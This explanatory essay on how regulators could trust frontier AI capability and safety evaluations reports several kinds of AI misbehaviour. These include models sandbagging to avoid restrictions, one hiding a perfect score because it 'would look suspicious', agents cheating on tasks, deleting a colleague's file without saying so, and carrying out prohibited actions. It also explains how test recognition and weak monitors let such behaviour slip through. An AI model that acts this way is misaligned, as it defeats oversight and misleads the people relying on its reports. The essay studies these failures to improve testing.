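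A developer can also change the threshold. Anthropic revised the wording of CB-2 on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it released Mythos 5, to "better track the threat model of concern". In March 2025, the equivalent threshold was whether a model could substantially help state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic wrote in the Mythos 5 card that it thought the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. That seems to meet the 2025 threshold, but it isn't enough for the new one, which requires a model to be able to replace a world-leading specialist.

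The new wording may well be better, since it describes the obstacle more precisely. But an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic would have reached the same judgement under the old wording.

Something similar happened with the threshold for automating AI research, which Anthropic reaches if AI plausibly doubles the rate of AI progress. In July the company specified that a large speed-up compared with a world without AI tools doesn't count unless overall progress is getting faster, explaining that the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Mowshowitz reports that in November METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic by about 1.9 times, and possibly by as much as 3. He thinks Anthropic should have treated this threshold as crossed. Anthropic can answer that the estimate measures a different kind of speed-up,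 but that answer depends partly on wording it adopted four months earlier.

Anthropic's policy says that third parties should probably decide which developers have to make a case for safety and whether the case is good enough. It also says that no established organisations or procedures exist for the kind of public review Anthropic wants, so the company is treating such reviews as an experiment. Yet the policy requires an external review only when a risk report covers a model over the AI research threshold and leaves out important information, or when the Trust asks for one, so a disputed judgement about biology wouldn't normally lead to a review. Anthropic also commissions a yearly check on whether it followed its own procedures, but that check doesn't cover whether its conclusions were right.

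Outside testing doesn't fill this gap by itself. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Opus 5.5 and evaluated only the model's effect on AI research. It wrote that the work wasn't meant to verify claims about any of Anthropic's thresholds. Anthropic could review and edit the published summary, though METR approved the final text.

Even an honest and independent tester would have trouble showing that a model lacks an ability. One workable plan proves that a model can produce one, but failed attempts are much weaker evidence that it can't. If eight teams try and none succeeds, the chance of success could still plausibly be as high as about 31%, by the calculation used for Utah's pilots. The testers may also have used the model badly, or the model may have underperformed on purpose.

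Developers have handled doubt about whether a model has reached a threshold in two ways. OpenAI recently announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical abilities in cybersecurity, the highest level in its framework, after rating its earlier models only High. The doubt counted against the model, as it did when Anthropic released Opus 4. With the CB-2 threshold, Anthropic has accepted some doubt and still placed its models below the threshold.

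Treating a model as over the threshold whenever there is doubt would be safer, but classifiers also block some harmless requests, so vaccine researchers may lose help they need. Still, when a weapon could kill as many people as COVID-19, a developer should need strong evidence before deciding that a model is below the threshold, and "less clear than before" is weak evidence.

It is also hard to judge whether the safeguards are good enough. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says that OpenAI's safeguards against misuse are sensible in direction but leave "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". The essay treats misuse in general as less worrying, because a company that serves a model over the internet can withdraw it once small-scale misuse comes to light. This is a fair point about most crime, but it is less reassuring about a pandemic, which might begin with the first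 successful misuse.

### Making the decision checkable

Mowshowitz's question suggests the first reform. Before testing a model, the developer should publish a result that would count as crossing the threshold. In 2024, Anthropic gave three reasons for abandoning such tests: they may miss new dangers, they may be stricter than the real threshold requires, and the best tests change often. The first reason doesn't apply if a model that reaches the published result gets the safeguards, and a model that falls short can still get them on other evidence. The developer could replace an outdated test as long as it did so before seeing how the new model performed, and the same condition should apply to rewording the threshold.

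This would sometimes restrict a model that wasn't dangerous, but the developer could reduce how often that happens by choosing a test that closely matches the definition.

The policy almost describes such a test for CB-2. Researchers could recruit teams of recent PhDs and give them a difficult design problem with a harmless virus. A third of the teams would have only the AI models of 2023, a third would also have the new model, and a third would have a world-leading specialist instead. Independent graders would score each plan's feasibility out of 10 without knowing which group wrote it. If the second group does about as well as the third, the model can replace the specialist, at least on that problem.

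The trial wouldn't need to be very large. If a specialist raised the average score by two points, and scores within a group typically varied by about two points, 17 teams in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the specialist's effect. Finding 17 specialists would be difficult when only a few hundred exist, but one specialist could advise several teams at different times. Showing that the model's teams fell clearly short of the specialists' teams would take more teams if the gap between them were smaller than two points.

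An outside body should run the trial on a version of the model without classifiers, with enough time to learn how to get the best results from it. The developer shouldn't be able to edit the findings. Some details of the plans would be too dangerous to publish, so a government laboratory could check whatever the testers held back. The scores would not help an attacker, but they would let anyone check whether the model had crossed a threshold set in advance. For example, the developer might say beforehand that the model crosses the threshold if it gives teams at least half the benefit of a specialist. If teams then averaged 2 with the old models, 5 with the new one and 6 with a specialist, the new model would have provided three-quarters of that benefit, and the developer would have to put the safeguards in place.

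## Can a test be trusted when the system may recognise it?

A trial like that would work only if the model tried as hard for the testers as it would for a real attacker. Anyone who relies on a competence test assumes that the system behaves the same way when nobody is testing it. Volkswagen exploited this assumption for years by selling diesel cars with software that recognised the emissions test and turned up the pollution controls during it. The cars passed the test but polluted far more on the road.

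Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software on purpose, but a language model can pick up similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. It may behave better when it recognises a test, do badly on purpose, or have learnt to aim for a high score instead of a good result.

### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Some clues are easy to spot, such as a medical record with no spelling mistakes or a moral dilemma that is a little too neat. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from tests and real use, and asked them which came from tests. On the scale used earlier for sepsis alarms, where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

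Recognising a test does no harm if the model behaves the same anyway, but recognition seems to have affected the results of Claude Sonnet 4.5, another model from 2025. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk on research into models' inner workings, uses this model as a case study. It did very well on Anthropic's tests for misbehaviour, but often remarked that it was probably being tested. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the internal patterns linked to that recognition, the model misbehaved somewhat more often, so some of its good score came from recognising the test.

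### Doing badly on purpose

Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately scores below its real ability. This is a particular worry for capability thresholds, where a model that scores low avoids restrictions.

In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that OpenAI's o3 sometimes deliberately gave wrong answers after reading that a high score would stop its deployment. Researchers still disagree about why. Some blame ambiguous instructions, but Apollo's team found that neither following instructions nor trying to please an imagined grader fully explained the wrong answers.

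*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a more recent case from Anthropic's own testing. A Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A regulator can't use one case and one artificial set-up to estimate how often this happens.

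Testers can easily catch a system that hides its ability by getting every question wrong. On questions with four options, a system that knows nothing gets about a quarter right, and its chance of getting 20 in a row wrong is 0.75²⁰, or about 0.3%. A score of zero would therefore suggest that it knew which answers to avoid. But a system that hid its ability by answering at random would score about the same as an ignorant one. In that case, testers can train a copy briefly on a few correct answers. If its score on other questions jumps, it probably had the ability already.

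### Learning to please the grader

Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the attempt, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The developer hopes the model will learn to do what users want, but it may instead learn to do what the grader rewards, which Højmark and colleagues call reward-seeking. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the same team's shorter account, gives an example. A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of data indicated that a grader was rewarding even numbers, and the model answered 4.

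It is normally hard to tell whether a model serves its users or its grader, because its behaviour is the same either way whenever the grader rewards what users want. Højmark and colleagues separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took versions of o3 from successive stages of one training run, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks in which the grader rewarded one style of code and users preferred the opposite. They trained the other on documents with the preferences swapped. In some versions of the experiment, OpenAI's leadership took the place of the users.

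The documents described what each party wanted but not how models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. Putting the preferences in a prompt would have been simpler, but a capable model might not believe them, or might realise that it was in a test, as GPT-5.5 did when it saw such a prompt.

Let *f* be a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks instead of single ones, and let *R* be the share of runs in which the model uses it. The measure is

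gap = *R*(grader wants *f*, users don't) − *R*(users want *f*, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Across 14 coding evaluations, the gap tended to grow during training. It stayed fairly flat when the conflict was between users and OpenAI's leadership, with no grader involved, so the later versions hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

Nobody is harmed by the wrong quotation marks, so the team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, although it couldn't finish the task without it. The documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task finished and the other wanting honesty. The table shows how often the model broke its promise:

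| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewarded finishing the task about doubled the early version's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late version's odds by nearly 70. The 9% should worry a regulator most, because the late version would have looked fairly trustworthy on an honesty test if it had worked out what the testers were grading.

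The team checked the method on models whose aims it already knew. It trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the user, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please. On a version that other researchers had trained to cheat, the average gap in the grader's favour was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model.

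These are good results, but they come from coding tasks and from unfinished versions of a model released in 2025. Safety training might have reduced the effect, or it might have taught the model that graders reward honesty. Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers use more reinforcement learning, because guessing what the grader will reward helps in almost any task.

### How often do agents cheat?

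A model that aims for high marks will sometimes cheat when the grader is easy to fool. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security start-up Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

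Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 such scenarios and averaged the results. These are some of them:

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
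| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The plausible range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models could easily change, but the difference between the top and the bottom is far too large to be luck. Google has models at 8.0% and 62.8%, so a regulator can't judge a model by its maker. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, although it also sells private ones to developers.

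A low cheating rate could mean that a model doesn't cheat, or that it recognises the test and avoids cheating during it. Gray Swan keeps its scenarios private, which stops models from memorising them but not from recognising them as tests. The high rates are easier to interpret, since a model that cheats in more than half its runs clearly isn't behaving well just for the test.

Cheating also inflates ability scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. On average, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheats such as looking up published solutions. Strict warnings cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, though a few models cheated more after a warning.

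An agent that behaves well on its own may still behave badly in a team. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms*, found that agents which rarely cheated by themselves usually cheated after seeing a teammate do so. When the teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. A hospital that plans to run several agents together should therefore test them together.

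Evidence of this interest in scores also comes from outside experiments. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) recounts METR's finding in August 2026 that agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation had been preoccupied with how they would be scored.

### Understanding the job and still failing

The inner property that matters here is what the system aims at, which is separate from whether it understands the job. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) checked for cheating in its own cybersecurity tests, where it never prompted a model to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models cheated. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about prohibited actions and then carried them out, so its problem was not a failure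 to understand the rule.

This is a problem for the view that understanding predicts behaviour outside the test. A sound internal model of pharmacology helps a prescribing system achieve whatever it aims at. Suppose it aims at the reviewing doctor's approval, and doctors rarely query a renewal when the patient's answers look complete. The system could then learn to write summaries that look complete. Its agreement rate would rise, but patients would be no safer, and nobody would know what the system would do once the reviews stopped.

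A process test would not settle the question either. If testers change a case so that the patient's kidney function is worse, a system that aims at good marks will lower the dose, because the lower dose earns them.

Licensing boards have long known that a candidate can pass every examination and then steal from her clients, so they also check her character. They ask about convictions and past discipline, and often take references from people who have worked with her. None of this proves that she is honest, but most of it concerns things she did when no examiner was watching, and she is unlikely to have behaved well for decades just to impress a licensing board.

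A new model has no record of real use. Most of its history is training, much of it graded. Earlier models have records of use, but these are poor. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts. Nobody has verified the reports, and they can't be turned into a rate without knowing how many tasks went well. The ALEC bill requires background checks on a company's owners, but these don't show what its system aims at.

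Testers have one advantage over a licensing board, which is that they can put copies of the same model in thousands of tempting situations and see what each copy does. But the more easily the model can tell that it is being tested, the less reliable the results are.

### Does looking inside help?

If a model can hide its aims in its actions and writing, the obvious alternative is to inspect its internal activity. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) describe one way to do this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They train one copy of a model to turn a snapshot of its internal activity, a long list of numbers, into a passage of English, and a second copy to rebuild the numbers from the English alone. The closer the rebuilt numbers are to the originals, the more information the English must have carried.

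When researchers applied the method to Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the English descriptions indicated that the model sometimes took a situation to be a test without saying so. The researchers confirmed their main findings by other methods. This was necessary because the training rewards accurate numbers rather than truthful English, so a description could in principle carry the right information in a misleading form.

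Højmark and colleagues report related results from Anthropic's system cards. In about 5% of sampled training episodes for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of internal activity detected signs that the model was aware of a grader, including in some episodes where neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. With Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal pattern for the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its marks in training. This second result is stronger evidence because it shows that the pattern affected what the model did.

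Tools for examining a model's internal activity are becoming more necessary as models' written reasoning becomes less informative. Lindsey (2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Tools that translate internal activity into text now support monitors that Anthropic runs on models in use, but the team considers the tools too unreliable to be the primary line of defence.

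The company admits this even though it has the most to gain from claiming otherwise, and simple arithmetic shows why caution makes sense. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of the runs in which a model is secretly aiming at the wrong thing, but also 1% of innocent runs. If one run in 1,000 is bad, then in 100,000 runs the monitor will flag 90 bad ones and 999 innocent ones. It will miss ten bad runs, and more than nine in ten of its alarms will be false. Such a monitor would help decide which cases a person should read, but a regulator couldn't approve a system on the grounds that the monitor had flagged nothing.

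Developers could also make a monitor unreliable by using it in training. If a model is penalised whenever the monitor flags it, training may remove the bad aim or only the signs of it that the monitor can detect.

### Unannounced tests and monitoring in use

A functionalist can reply that none of this requires looking inside the system. If a system behaves differently when it recognises a test, that difference is itself behaviour, and regulators can observe it by checking without warning. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed Volkswagen's cars by measuring their exhaust on ordinary roads, without needing to read the software.

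For a prescribing system, a regulator could slip invented patients into the ordinary queue. It could also check a random sample of real renewals. There is some evidence that monitoring works when people use it. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists cases in which agents overstepped or deceived. No agent in these cases effectively disabled its monitors or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught every case, though the list includes only incidents that somebody noticed. In a passage that Henry quotes, OpenAI wrote that the monitoring it now uses would have alerted its security team to a July 2026 break-in by its agents more than a day earlier, but that it wasn't running at the time.

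Constant monitoring might make a system safe to use even if it aims only to please its graders. If it can never tell which cases will be checked, its best policy is to do well on all of them. Similarly, many people drive more carefully where they expect speed cameras, which makes the road safer whatever their motives.

Planting test cases among those of real patients is a strong answer to this concern for routine work, but only if the system can't tell which cases are planted. By the rule of three, 300 planted cases without a serious error suggest a serious error rate below 1%. If the system recognises 90% of them and takes special care with those, only the other 30 are informative, and the serious error rate on real patients could be as high as about 10%.

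Monitoring also works only as well as the person or program doing it. A system that aims to satisfy a reviewer will also do what she mistakenly approves of, and if she sees only the file, it has no reason to attend to what the file leaves out. Monitoring also comes too late when one bad act could do enormous damage, such as helping someone make a weapon. For those uses, a regulator does need evidence about the system's aims before it is deployed.

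### What would restore trust in the results

The easiest improvement is to check whether the system can recognise the test. Testers would mix their cases with real ones, remove the names, and ask the system to tell them apart, as Needham and colleagues did. A score near 0.5, which is chance level, would be reassuring, though the system might also sort badly on purpose. Testers should therefore also compare its decisions on planted cases with its decisions on similar real ones, because it can only make those match by behaving consistently.

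Tests should also include opportunities to cheat that testers can automatically detect an agent using. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds these into programming tasks, so testers don't have to rely on another model's opinion of whether an agent cheated. Like Kouremetis, developers should then publish both how many tasks the system passed and how many it passed without cheating.

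Auditors need testing as well, because an auditor's report that a model has no hidden aim is weak evidence if nobody knows how often that auditor misses one. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) describe an exercise where four teams investigated a model that its makers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading and to hide that it was doing so. A regulator could give would-be auditors ten models, some with a planted aim and some without, and accredit only those who could tell them apart.

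For high-risk uses, an outside body should also run a test like Højmark and colleagues' on the version the developer plans to release. It would give two copies of the prescribing system different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards quick approvals while doctors want caution, and in the other the reverse is true. Both copies would then decide the same 300 renewals for patients with failing kidneys.

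Developers shouldn't use this test in training because later models might learn to distrust the documents, a worry a reader raised in the online discussion of *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. The test also requires access to the model itself, so a developer would have to let the outside body work on its premises.

If the first copy approved 60 of the dangerous renewals and the second approved three, a good score on the ordinary test would mostly show that the system had guessed what the testers wanted. If both copies approved about three, the regulator would have good reason to think the system would be just as careful with real patients.
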